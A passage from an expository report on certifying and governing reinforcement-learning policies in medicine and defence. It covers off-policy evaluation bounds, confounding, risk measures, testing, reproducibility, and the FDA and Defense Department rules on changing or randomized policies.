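It multiplies the patient's result by this weight and averages over all patients. If the old policy gave some dose to a quarter of the patients in a state and the new policy would give it to half, each patient who received that dose counts twice. With correct probabilities, the weighted average equals the new policy's value, apart from sampling error. This form of off-policy evaluation is called *importance weighting*.

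The sampling error can be very large. Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the largest possible weighted result. If the new policy always gives a dose that the old policy gave 5% of the time, weights reach 20, and a margin of 0.05 takes

20² × 600 = 240,000 records

Long episodes make this worse because the ratios multiply across decisions. In the earlier example, a fair coin flip chose between two doses at each of 35 decisions. If the new policy always gives the higher dose, the rare patient who received that dose every time has a weight of 2³⁵, or about 34 billion. A new policy that gives the higher dose with probability 0.6 has weights of at most 1.2³⁵, or about 590, but certifying it would still take about 210 million records.

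Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, developed a lower confidence bound that usually needs far fewer. They replace every weighted result above a ceiling c with c itself. As long as results are never negative, this can only lower the expected average, so a lower bound on the clipped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. They then base the margin on how much the clipped results actually vary. If s is their standard deviation, the margin is

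√( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

With c = 20 and s = 1, a margin of 0.05 takes about 8,500 records instead of 240,000. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds two conditions. The analyst must choose c without looking at the evaluation sample and, if some rewards are negative, must first shift the scale using a known lower limit.

### Changing policy only after a pass

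A program that searches for a better policy will tend to pick one that looks good by luck. If it tests two bad policies on the same records and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%. With 20 bad policies and independent tests, the chance is about 64%.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) avoids this by splitting the records. The algorithm works as follows:

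1. Use a fifth of the records to search for one candidate policy.
2. Calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value from the other four-fifths.
3. Return the candidate if the bound reaches a level that the user set in advance. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The probability that the algorithm returns a policy whose value is below the required level is then at most δ. The algorithm may also return no policy, in which case the hospital keeps its current one.

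Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of calculating the bound. The clipping method is exact, while the *t*-test and a resampling method called the bootstrap use approximations that may fail when a few records have very large weights. The required level was the estimated performance of the initial policy, and δ was 0.05. On Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill, the exact method found a certified improvement with 900 recorded attempts but never changed the policy with 50. The bootstrap found improvements with as few as 50. The rate of wrongly approved policies stayed under the 5% limit. It was below 0.6% on Mountain Car and zero on both a small grid problem and an advertising problem based on real company data.

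The exact method needed only 400 attempts when the search considered mixtures of the old and new action probabilities. If the old policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and a candidate may move at most halfway towards any other policy, the new probability stays between 0.2 and 0.7. Thomas and colleagues impose this limit to stop the search from fitting chance patterns in a small sample, but it also keeps the weights small. In the example with 35 decisions, a policy that moves a fifth of the way from the coin flip towards "always the higher dose" has weights up to 590, compared with 34 billion for always giving the higher dose. A stochastic policy close to the old one can therefore be much easier to certify than a deterministic one.

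*Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) gives a larger example from online advertising. Under the existing policy, people clicked on 0.432% of the advertisements. From 100,000 records, the exact method certified at 95% confidence that a new policy would achieve at least 0.447%. The new policy's actual rate, which Thomas estimated separately, was about 0.496%. So the certificate established an improvement of about 3% when the real improvement was about 15%. A company can collect 100,000 records of web visits quickly, while many hospitals would need years to see that many patients with one condition.

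Repeating the procedure in small batches can use data better than running it once. On Mountain Car, the two approximate methods produced policies with an average score of about 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, from a single batch of 200 attempts. When the algorithm collected the attempts in batches of 50, each under the latest approved policy, the score was between 0.7 and 0.86. This supports having a hospital use a series of fixed policies. But δ applies to each new policy separately, so after ten updates at δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one policy is worse than the required level could be as high as 50%.

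Other methods limit where the new policy may differ from the old. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes one called SPIBB, which aims for

Pr( V(new) ≥ V(old) − ζ ) > 1 − δ

where ζ is a loss that the user is willing to accept. Suppose the old policy gives 8 units to 50% of patients in a state, 10 units to 45% and 14 units to 5%, and there are too few records of 14 units to judge it. SPIBB keeps giving 14 units to 5% of patients and moves the other 95% to whichever of the two smaller doses looks better. Caution here preserves some of the old policy's randomness, since the hospital has evidence about the old policy as a whole.

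*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies the same fallback rule to language-model systems that generate several answers and keep one. Its method increases the number of answers only if a lower bound on the improvement is positive. The no-harm guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes accurate as the sample grows, whereas the clipping bound holds for any sample size.

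### Errors outside δ

In all these methods, δ accounts only for the risk that chance produced a misleading sample of patients. Poor coverage, hidden differences between patients and changed conditions can each undermine a certificate, and a smaller δ does not protect against any of them.

Coverage is poor if the old policy rarely or never did what the new one would do. If it never gave a certain dose, no record carries weight for that dose, and Thomas and colleagues note that the weighted average then underestimates the new policy's value. The lower bound stays valid but may be too low to be useful. Steier treats coverage as a factor that multiplies the amount of data a guarantee needs. If coverage is poor enough, the guarantee is vacuous even for an otherwise simple problem, and Steier advises against deployment until more data are available. Synthetic records may help somewhat, and *PERRY*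 (2025) proposes two ways to calculate confidence intervals from real and synthetic data combined.

Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that policies learned entirely from recorded data are often unsafe or overly cautious, mainly because off-policy evaluation is difficult. When they tested a method that lets the user request a level of safety cost, the actual cost exceeded the request on some tasks and was needlessly low on others. They propose keeping the learned policy but cautiously adjusting the requested levels of reward and cost during real use, with a high-probability guarantee on the expected cost. This guarantee therefore depends on data collected during use as well as the original records.

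*Unmeasured confounding* arises when doctors' choices depended on something that the records omit and that also affects results. Suppose records of 1,000 similar patients show that 300 got the strong drug and that it failed in 60 of them. Each of the 300 stands in for 1/0.3, or 3.33, patients, so the estimated failure rate for the whole group is

60 × 3.33 / 1,000 = 20%

Now suppose that doctors tended to avoid the drug in patients who looked frail, and that for these patients the odds of getting it were half what the records suggest. The odds fall from 3:7 to 1.5:7, which is a probability of 0.176, and each such patient should have stood in for 5.67 patients. If all 60 failures were frail patients, the true failure rate is

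60 × 5.67 / 1,000 = 34%

Ten times as many records would not narrow the gap between 20% and 34%. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) discusses models in which the analyst assumes a limit on how strongly hidden factors influenced the doctors' choices, then works out the worst case. It also presents bounds that hold under any amount of confounding. Because these bounds assume so little, they can be very conservative, and an analyst who wants tighter ones has to defend a stronger assumption about the doctors.

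Data collected by randomly assigning actions with known probabilities avoid this problem, and they provide good coverage if no probability is too small, as in HeartSteps.

Conditions may also change after the hospital collects the data. Thomas and colleagues assume that the mix of patients and their responses stay the same, and they warn that their guarantees are otherwise only approximate. One partial solution is to treat the setting as random. If a hospital group tests a policy at 29 randomly chosen hospitals and it performs well enough at all of them, the group can be 95% confident that it would do so at 90% or more of its hospitals. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* extends this idea to policies fitted to the sampled settings, for which simple counting would be too optimistic. The method doesn't require knowing the distribution of settings,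 but new settings must come from the same distribution as the sample, so it does not cover a new disease or an opponent who changes tactics.

### Scoring villages in Vietnam

The Vietnam War scoring system shows how much a certificate may depend on assumptions when coverage is poor. Jia and colleagues studied the last quarter of 1969, when the US Air Force targeted 1,024 of the 1,954 regions in the system. Their data included 20 intermediate scores for each region, such as those for enemy military activity and public health, and the final security score that the system calculated from them. Surveys from January 1970 showed whether each region did well or badly on safety, the economy and civic society.

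Hidden confounding of the security score is not a major concern, because a known formula computed the score from recorded inputs. But the formula was deterministic, so the records never show the same inputs with a different score, and importance weighting cannot estimate the effect of assigning one.

Jia and colleagues used a statistical model called a *Gaussian process* to extend the observed patterns to scores that a region never received. The model assumes that regions with similar inputs respond similarly. They used it to calculate the expected benefit and the probability of harm for each possible score, then applied their limit on the average probability of harm.

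One of their examples shows how the limit changes the choice. Treatment has an expected benefit of 10 with a variance of 100 in one group, and an expected benefit of 1 with a variance of 0.1 in another. A decision-maker who considers only expected benefit treats both groups. The probability of harm is about 16% in the first group and less than 0.1% in the second. If the groups are equally large, treating the first adds about 8 percentage points to the average risk, so under a 5% limit the decision-maker treats only the second group and gives up most of the expected benefit.

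In the war data, a looser limit led to larger changes in the decision tables and better expected results. With a limit of 10%, the new tables gave the overall military score less influence on the final score. When Jia and colleagues revised the tables throughout the system to improve economic or civic results, enemy military activity and presence lost a particularly large share of their influence.

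Simulations by Jia and colleagues suggest that limiting risk can raise average results. With small or noisy samples, a limit of about 5% did better than no limit because it prevented changes that the data hardly supported. But when coverage was missing, as it was in Vietnam, a stronger assumption that similar regions respond similarly led to more extrapolation and more harm. The main findings about the war held up when they varied this assumption, but no analysis of these records can check how a region would have responded to a score that the system never gave to regions like it.

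The analysis also assumes that the score used to guide air strikes in one region does not affect other regions, which would be wrong if bombing drove insurgents into neighbouring villages. It averages over how commanders used the old scores, but they might have reacted differently to a new system that rated most regions as more secure. The calculated probability of harm includes neither possibility. The study can help find changes that deserve a trial, but its evidence is too weak to certify a new scoring system for immediate use.

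### Certifying a mixture of diagnosis rules

In *Safe to Stop?*, Wu and Rus (2026) explain exactly when a mixture can have its own certificate. They study a program that diagnoses patients with abdominal pain. At each stage, a language model proposes a diagnosis and the next test. A separate stopping rule then accepts the diagnosis, orders the test or hands the case to a human. At most 25% of the accepted diagnoses should be wrong, and the program should handle at least 70% of patients without human help. Without the 70% target, a rule could achieve a low error rate by handing over nearly every patient.

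Wu and Rus used the emergency-department records of 1,834 patients, with nine possible diagnoses and 12 types of test. They used 1,100 patients to build the system, 367 for the certification test and 367 for a final evaluation. Their mixture contains three deterministic stopping rules. For each new patient, the program draws one rule, with probabilities of about 0.32, 0.04 and 0.63, and follows it until the case ends. Three rules are enough for the same reason that a constrained MDP with two limits needs at most three deterministic policies.

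In the certification sample, the program accepted 280 diagnoses, of which 51 were wrong, an error rate of 18.2%. An *exact binomial test* asks how likely so few errors would be if the true rate were 25%:

Pr( at most 51 errors in 280 ) ≈ 0.0043

A similar calculation for the second target gives a probability of about 0.0044 that a program which really handles only 70% of patients would handle 280 or more out of 367. Because the mixture has to meet both targets, the larger of the two probabilities counts, and it is well below 0.05.

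This test is valid for a mixture under three conditions:

- Before anyone looks at the correct diagnoses, the researchers freeze the rules, their probabilities and the method of drawing.
- The patients in the sample are independent and representative of future patients.
- The program makes a new, independent draw for every patient.

Under these conditions, each accepted diagnosis has the same probability of being wrong, and that probability already includes the chance of drawing a worse rule. The number of errors then follows the binomial distribution, as it would for a deterministic rule. The third condition fails if the program draws one rule for the whole sample, because a bad draw would then affect every patient. A hospital that does this and keeps the same rule afterwards can certify that rule, but it learns nothing about the other two.

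Wu and Rus did not meet the first condition, because they had seen the correct diagnoses during earlier work. They therefore present the result as exploratory and say that a real certificate would need a new group of patients. The records also lacked results for most of the tests the program ordered, so the program could perform quite differently in a working emergency department.

With that caveat, their figures allow a direct comparison of the mixture with the best deterministic rule.

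| | Deterministic rule | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound on error rate | 22.6% | 22.4% |
| 95% lower bound on share of patients handled | 73.2% | 72.4% |
| Average cost per patient, in relative units | 6.47 | 5.57 |
| Passes when repeating the design on 20 different splits of the data | 15 | 6 |

The bounds are almost the same for the randomized and deterministic policies. The deterministic rule does better in the last row. In five of the 20 repetitions, no mixture met the design targets. In others, the optimization probably chose a mixture that barely met them to save money, which left little room for error in the later test. A designer could correct this with stricter targets and keep the random draw.

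Randomizing can strengthen a certificate. In *Policy Learning with Confidence*, Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025) calculate a lower bound for every available policy, choose the policy with the highest bound, and report that bound as the guarantee. Since all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, the reported bound needs no further correction for the selection. They apply the rule to public spending and find that spreading a budget over several programmes gives a more precisely estimated return than putting it all into the programme with the highest estimated return.

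Suppose separate trials estimate the benefit of drug A and of drug B at 1.5, each with a standard error of 0.4. If a hospital gives each drug to a random half of its patients, the estimated average benefit is still 1.5, but its standard error falls to 0.4/√2, or about 0.28, because the errors of the two trials partly cancel. For three options at 95% confidence, the margin is about two standard errors.

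lower bound for A or B alone: 1.5 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.70

lower bound for the half-and-half mixture: 1.5 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.94

The mixture has the stronger guarantee, although its true value cannot be higher than the better drug's. So randomizing does not always weaken a guarantee. Drawing one of a learning algorithm's past policies gives weak assurance because nobody has tested the policy drawn, not because the draw is random. A frozen mixture with a new draw for each patient can pass the same test as any other policy. The test does not address the complaint that similar patients get different treatment.

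### What a certificate means for one person

If a hospital certifies that a policy succeeds in at least 90% of cases, the policy may still fail one patient in ten, and those failures may be concentrated in particular groups. In the final evaluation by Wu and Rus, the mixture's overall error rate was about 16%. It was wrong in 3 of the 85 cases of appendicitis it handled, 9 of the 18 cases of diverticulitis, and all 10 cases of nonspecific abdominal pain. The deterministic rules in the mixture can have the same problem, because a test of the average error rate does not limit the rate for any one disease.

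A *chance constraint* limits how often a bad outcome may occur. In the insulin example, the hospital might require that at most 5% of patients spend fewer than 20 of their 35 periods in range:

Pr( periods in range < 20 ) ≤ 0.05

This probability refers to patients, so it is separate from δ. The hospital can certify the constraint with 95% confidence if none of 59 test patients has a bad outcome. Under this constraint, very good results for some patients cannot offset bad results for others, as they can under a bound on the average. But the constraint does not measure how far below 20 a patient's result falls.

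*Conditional value at risk* measures that severity. At a level of 10%, it is the average result among the worst-off tenth of patients. Three policies with the same value show the difference.

| Results | Average periods in range | Share of patients below 20 | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 for everybody | 27 | 0% | 27 |
| 28 for nine in ten, 18 for the rest | 27 | 10% | 18 |
| 30 for nine in ten, 0 for the rest | 27 | 10% | 0 |

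A guarantee about value treats all three policies alike. A chance constraint separates the first from the other two, and only conditional value at risk distinguishes the second from the third. For a share α of patients, it equals

the largest value, over all cut-offs c, of c − E( max(c − result, 0) ) / α

The expectation is the average shortfall below c. Dividing by α attributes the whole shortfall to the worst-off share of patients, but also magnifies sampling error. With α = 0.1 and results between 0 and 1, a simple Hoeffding bound can need 100 times as many patients as a bound on the average, or 60,000 instead of 600. Sharper methods need fewer, but still only one patient in ten provides information about the worst tenth.

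Both measures still describe a population. A patient who hears that the worst tenth average 18 periods does not know whether to expect 18 or 28. Separate certificates for separate groups are more informative, but each group needs its own data. If a hospital wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% in all nine of its diagnostic groups, each group needs 517 cases without a failure after the usual correction for multiple tests, up from 299. The evaluation by Wu and Rus included only 17 patients with nonspecific abdominal pain.

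Even with unlimited data, we could not tell how many individuals a new policy harms. Suppose large randomized trials establish that an old drug works for 50% of patients and a new one for 60%. The new drug could work for everyone the old one helped, plus another 10% of patients. It could also fail 40% of all patients whom the old drug would have helped, and help the 50% whom the old drug would have failed. Both possibilities produce identical trial results, because each patient gets only one of the drugs. Jia and colleagues make this point about their own measure of harm, which they define for groups of regions with the same recorded characteristics. Without further assumptions, a hospital can certify only an upper limit on individual harm, which is 40% in this example.

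## Whether a fixed policy is easier to understand, test and answer for

A certificate can establish that a policy performs well enough on average, but the people who use the policy also want to understand its decisions, find dangerous mistakes in it, and explain what happened when a patient is harmed. Keeping the policy fixed helps in some ways, but it does not make the policy readable. Supporters of a single fixed policy often expect it to help with all three aims. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, for instance, named accountability and reproducibility among their concerns about randomized policies.

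### Reading a policy

A hospital could print a very short dosing policy on a card. This one is invented:

1. If glucose is below 5 mmol/L, give no insulin.
2. Otherwise, if glucose has stayed above 10 since the last dose, give 2 units more than last time.
3. Otherwise, repeat the last dose.

A nurse can work out the next dose by hand, and a careful reader will notice that rule 2 puts no upper limit on the dose. If an infection keeps a patient's glucose high, the dose will be 20 units higher after ten decisions. The hospital can fix this by adding one line that caps the dose.

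Now suppose the policy is a small neural network. It takes 30 measurements, passes them through two layers of 64 units each and scores five possible doses, which requires 6,469 adjustable numbers. If the hospital freezes these numbers and always gives the dose with the highest score, the policy is fixed and deterministic, but nobody could find a missing upper limit by reading the numbers. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, call this opacity a considerable barrier to using reinforcement learning in clinics. Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024), in the RAND study *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, expect a similar problem in military command. They think distrust of unintuitive decisions may confine the technology to processes that people already carry out and can evaluate.

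A policy's form affects its readability more than randomness does. For example, "Guard depot A with probability 0.6" is stochastic but easy to read.

Mixtures can also be readable. A *decision tree* is a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a dose. Suppose a hospital has ten three-question trees, no two of which use the same measurement. If the hospital draws one tree at random for each patient, the doctor can follow that tree and explain the dose, though not why the patient got that tree. To predict the dose before the draw, the doctor has to follow all ten trees and add up the probabilities for each dose.

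The hospital could merge the ten trees into one stochastic policy with the same value, but that policy would be much harder to read than the mixture. The trees contain 30 yes-or-no questions in total, so there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible combinations of answers, and the merged policy may need different probabilities for each.

A readable policy may perform worse than an unreadable one. Suppose the neural network keeps patients in range for an average of 30 periods and a short list of rules averages 29.6. This small average difference may come entirely from the list leaving out kidney function, with nine patients in ten losing nothing and the tenth losing 4 periods. The hospital could then recover the loss by adding a rule for kidney function. If the loss instead came from hundreds of small interactions between measurements, no short list would recover it, and the hospital would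 have to decide whether readability is worth losing an average of 0.4 periods per patient.

Some developers keep the network and add software that explains its decisions afterwards. Zhao (2026) warns in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a plausible explanation of this kind is not evidence of what caused the decision. The software might attribute a high dose to high glucose when the network was responding to how often staff had ordered blood tests. Testers can check the explanation by changing one input at a time. If changing glucose leaves the dose the same, the explanation is wrong. With a stochastic network, they should compare the probabilities of the doses, because two sampled doses may differ by chance.

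Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) explain in *Trustworthy Autonomy* why testers need to understand a policy as much as its users do. Their report comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Nobody can test an autonomous system in every situation, so testers have to draw conclusions about situations they have not tried. If they know that a drone turns back whenever its battery falls below 20%, they can predict that it will do the same in new terrain. They have no basis for such a prediction if the system is a black box. Porter and colleagues add that commercial secrecy can turn a transparent system into a black box for its testers, as has already happened with several systems.

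### What the tests have to cover

A hospital will want to check that a policy obeys strict rules, such as "never give insulin when glucose is below 4", and keeps the probability of harm within a limit.

| Policy | Checking a strict rule | Checking the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Check one dose in each state | Average over patients' responses |
| Stochastic | Check every dose with a probability above zero | Average over responses and random choices |
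| Mixture, with a draw for each patient | Check every policy in the mixture | Average the policies' risks, using the probabilities of the draw |
| Still learning | Check every policy that learning could produce, or block forbidden doses separately | Repeat after each update, or find a limit that covers all possible updates |

Deterministic policies are easier to test if testers can see only the doses a policy gives. Testing a state once shows what the policy will always do there. If a stochastic policy gives a forbidden dose in some state with probability 1 in 1,000, testing that state 100 times has less than a 10% chance of revealing the problem. This advantage mostly disappears if testers can read the policy's probabilities, because they can see immediately that the forbidden dose has a probability above zero.

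A neural network that takes continuous measurements has too many possible inputs to check one by one. Verification software can instead calculate the range of each output over a range of inputs. Suppose that whenever glucose is between 3 and 4, the score for "no insulin" is at least 2 and the scores for all other doses are at most 1. A policy that picks the dose with the highest score then gives no insulin anywhere in that range, as the rule requires. If the output ranges overlap, the software splits the input range into smaller ones and repeats the calculation.

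For a limit on the probability of harm, testers can use *probabilistic model checking*. This method combines the policy with a model of how patients respond and calculates the chance of reaching a bad state. Suppose the strong drug causes a severe reaction at 1 decision in 1,000 and the mild drug at 1 in 10,000. A policy that gives the strong drug with probability 0.3 at every decision has a risk per decision of

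0.3 × 0.001 + 0.7 × 0.0001 = 0.00037

If the risks stay the same throughout, the chance of at least one severe reaction in 35 decisions is

1 − (1 − 0.00037)³⁵ ≈ 1.3%

The calculation for a deterministic policy is almost the same, because patients respond unpredictably even when the doses are predictable. Always giving the mild drug has a risk of about 0.35%, and always giving the strong drug has a risk of about 3.4%. A mixture that randomly assigns each patient to one of these two policies, with probability 0.3 for the strong drug, also has an average risk of about 1.3%. But 30% of its patients face a risk of 3.4%, so the hospital should calculate the risk of each policy in the mixture as well as the average.

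Testers can extend the method to a stochastic neural network, whose probabilities vary from state to state. They group similar states and calculate lower and upper bounds on each dose's probability within the group. If the probability of the strong drug always lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the chance of a severe reaction lies between 0.98% and 1.6%. The testers can therefore verify a limit of 2%, but they would need smaller groups to verify a limit of 1.5%.

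The same calculation can cover a policy that is still learning. If separate software keeps the probability of the strong drug between 0.2 and 0.4, the risk stays below 1.6% however the policy changes within that range. HeartSteps had similar limits, though for a different purpose. A hospital can also block forbidden doses. Zhao recommends against representing a strict clinical exclusion only as a large penalty in the reward, because a program that maximizes total reward can incur the penalty when gains elsewhere outweigh it.

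All these methods depend on the model, which may be wrong, so developers also need realistic tests. In *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a paper on work funded by the US Army, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) present a procedure for testing trained policies. They first list the ways in which an action could be unsafe: it might be missing, happen in the wrong context, come too early or too late, or stop too soon. They then test the policy under disturbances such as sensor noise, delayed inputs and new obstacles.

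They demonstrated the procedure on a policy that steers a drone around obstacles:

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% |
| New type of obstacle | 90% |
| Heavy wind | 55% |
| Heavy wind, after training with wind | 95% |

The drone's policy was the same in the first three rows, so keeping it fixed did not preserve its performance when conditions changed. Training with wind solved most of the problem but produced a new policy, which may perform worse in calm weather than the old one. The developers would have to repeat the earlier tests to find out. They could instead keep the old policy and forbid flights in heavy wind, as limiting use is another countermeasure that Senczyszyn and colleagues list. Their presentation does not give the number of trials, so it is hard to tell how precise these rates are.

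A test result can also mislead when the mix of cases in the test differs from the mix in the field. Porter and colleagues imagine a system that looks for mines ahead of advancing troops. In a test on 200 routes, half of them mined, it detects 99 of the 100 mined routes and correctly clears 95 of the 100 safe ones, an accuracy of 97%. But if only 1 in 100 routes in the field is mined, just 17% of its alarms are correct, because most of them come from the far more numerous safe routes.

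Porter and colleagues also find that determinism helps testers less than one might expect. A deterministic system repeats its action only when every input is identical. Two scenes that a person would describe as "a truck behind some trees" will differ in light, distance and angle, and the system may treat them differently. To a tester, its behaviour is better described as random. Porter and colleagues therefore want systems to record their inputs, outputs and, where possible, the steps in between, so that testers can reproduce a decision exactly.

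They are much more negative about continual learning. They recommend that the US Department of Defense not pursue systems that change their decision processes during operations, at least for now. Such changes may make a system worse or have no effect. Testers would have to check continuously that the system had learned something useful and had not lost its old abilities.

Porter and colleagues also doubt that learning during operations would be fast enough. They cite a game-playing program from 2018 that needed 10,000 years of simulated play to reach a level that takes a person about 10,000 hours. That comparison may not apply to current systems, but the argument about testing does not depend on it.

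Porter and colleagues suggest that systems record unusual experiences in the field and that developers use these records for periodic retraining. Each new version then goes through a separate test before the whole fleet receives it. If someone insists on continual learning anyway, Porter and colleagues recommend frequent simple checks by the unit using the system, less frequent but more detailed checks by an expert, and regular upgrades that developers have formally tested.

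### Training again and replaying a decision

"Reproducible" can mean that a second training run would produce the same policy, or that someone can reconstruct a particular decision. A hospital's system may have either property without the other.

Researchers call a learning algorithm *replicable* if two runs on fresh data from the same source usually return exactly the same policy:

Pr( A(D₁, r) = A(D₂, r) ) ≥ 1 − ρ

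Here A is the algorithm, D₁ and D₂ are independent datasets, r is a list of random numbers that both runs share, and ρ is the permitted probability that the runs disagree. An output PAC guarantee doesn't imply replicability, because two runs can return different near-optimal policies. An algorithm that always returns "give 8 units" is perfectly replicable, whether or not that policy performs well.

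Ordinary algorithms are unstable when options are close. If two doses are equally good, two hospitals that each choose the dose with the higher average in their own data will disagree about half the time, however many patients they have.

They can agree more often if they share a random threshold. Before looking at the data, they draw a number t between −1 and 1 period. Each hospital then estimates how many more periods in range patients get with 10 units than with 8, and it chooses 10 units only if the estimate is above t. The hospitals disagree only when t falls between their two estimates. If the estimates differ by 0.1, the probability of this is

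0.1 / 2 = 0.05

The hospitals may choose the slightly worse dose, but they lose at most 1 period plus the estimation error. So using a random number in training can make the resulting deterministic policy more reproducible.

To reduce the probability of disagreement from 5% to 0.5%, the estimates have to be ten times closer together, which takes about a hundred times as many patients. The cost therefore grows like 1/ρ². It grows further when the policy depends on many comparisons. With N comparisons, each can disagree with probability at most about ρ/N, so the total amount of data grows like

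N³ / (ρ²ε²)

Finding a near-optimal policy alone takes about N/ε² samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 50 comparisons and ρ = 0.05, the replicable version of this simple method needs a million times as much data. More complex methods need less, but exact agreement still requires a lot of data.

Replicable algorithms originally required a separate estimate for each state and action. In 2025, researchers extended them to *linear function approximation*, in which the program calculates an action's value as a weighted sum of features, such as recent glucose and body weight. This allows for far more states, but every patient's data now affect the same few weights. A tiny change in a weight can change the dose for any patient near a boundary between doses, so the algorithm has to produce the same weights in both runs. Replicability is defined only for sets of data from the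 same source, so two hospitals with different kinds of patients may still get different policies.

Reconstructing one decision takes much less work. Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value, the *seed*. If the hospital records the seed, the patient's state and the version of the policy, an investigator can replay the draw. The investigator might find that the strong drug had a probability of 0.3 and the computer drew 0.27, so the patient got the strong drug. This confirms that the program followed its policy.

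Justifying a randomized policy requires giving the reason for randomizing, such as a shortage of beds or uncertainty about which drug is better. If a patient asks why the probability was 0.3, or why two people in the same condition got different drugs, telling them that the random draw was 0.27 does not answer the question.

A recorded seed also does not rule out cheating. If a member of staff wants a friend to get the strong drug and can try ten seeds before recording one, the chance that at least one gives the desired result is

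1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

The hospital can prevent this by having someone else fix the seed in advance and keep it secret until after the draw. Secrecy matters even more in defence, where an opponent who learned the seed could predict every patrol.

### Rules for medicine and defence

Answering for a decision requires knowing which policy was in use, what evidence supported it and who approved it. This is simple with a fixed policy because there is only one version. If a hospital retrains its program every week, it has 52 versions a year, and an investigator needs to know which one was used to treat a particular patient. Good records can show this, but each version still needs its own evidence and approval.

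In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many AI programs. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the devices then on the market were "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not change over time. A stochastic policy with frozen probabilities is locked in this sense. Some people also require a locked algorithm to give the same output whenever it gets the same input, which would exclude a stochastic policy.

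The FDA has since made it easier to change a device after authorization. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer's plan contain three things:

- the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, this exemption applies to an approved device only if the change is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The recommendations on what to include in the plan are not binding.

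For the insulin program, a plan might allow retraining every three months on new records, as long as the five doses stay the same and each version passes a fixed test. The plan would not cover adding a new drug. This arrangement works well for a series of fixed policies but badly for an unrestricted learner, because the manufacturer has to describe the changes and their likely effects in advance. None of the plan's three parts concerns whether the policy is deterministic.

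Zhao proposes a broader standard for healthcare that is not a regulatory certification. It has six stages of evidence: a clinically sensible formulation of the problem, data that can support the comparison, an estimate of the policy's value, stress tests, a study with patients, and monitoring after launch. If performance or conditions change materially, the hospital should review the policy, return to an earlier version or run a new study. The hospital can return to an earlier version only if it has kept one, so even a program that learns continually needs some saved fixed policies.

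Zhao accepts that randomizing can be appropriate, but wants researchers to report the probabilities as part of the policy instead of leaving them hidden in the software. How much freedom a program should have depends on whether its mistakes are reversible. Cautious learning during use may suit a phone message that costs little, while a drug or device may need evidence beforehand and close supervision. Zhao also wants each study to state who is responsible for approval and how staff can override the program.

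The main text for US weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It covers semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It does not cover cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons, so most military uses of reinforcement learning in planning or logistics fall outside it. An update to the directive was pending in July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

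The directive requires testing that provides "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt, but it does not require a deterministic policy. A stochastic policy can function as anticipated even though nobody can predict its next action. If a patrol program is meant to guard depot A with probability 0.6, testers should expect it to guard A on about 60 of 100 nights, with a typical deviation of about 5. A working program would reach 75 or more in only about one in a thousand such tests, so that result would suggest a fault.

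The Department of Defense also does not require a weapon's policy to stay the same. Tests must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the system to correct unintended behaviour. After initial operational testing, any further change must be tested to ensure that it has not weakened critical safety features. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, and a substantial change to the algorithm can require new approval. A weapon that kept learning in the field could therefore change in ways the officials had not approved.

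The table compares these documents. For the two research reports on defence, it covers only their recommendations.

| Document | Status | Position on changes to the policy | Position on randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Binding within the department | Allowed, with new tests and sometimes new approval | No requirement of determinism |
| FDA | Nonbinding guidance | Planned changes allowed without new submissions | Not one of the plan's three parts |
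| Porter and colleagues | Research advice | Periodic, tested updates; no learning during operations | No recommendation of determinism |
| Bunch and colleagues | Research advice | No specific recommendation; start with narrow applications | No recommendation of determinism |
| Zhao | Academic proposal | Monitoring, with review or a return to an earlier version | Report the probabilities |

Porter and colleagues offer the strongest support for a fixed policy, but even they want developers to replace it regularly. They also recommend introducing dangerous systems in stages, much as hospitals train junior doctors. The military would first use a system only for its least risky task, under supervision. Meanwhile, the system would record what it would have done in riskier tasks, and testers would use those records to decide whether to give it more freedom.

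None of these documents provides the legal framework for randomized decisions that Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke found missing. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service (2026) cites a US government paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's draft defence bill from June 2026 would make this requirement law and also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force.

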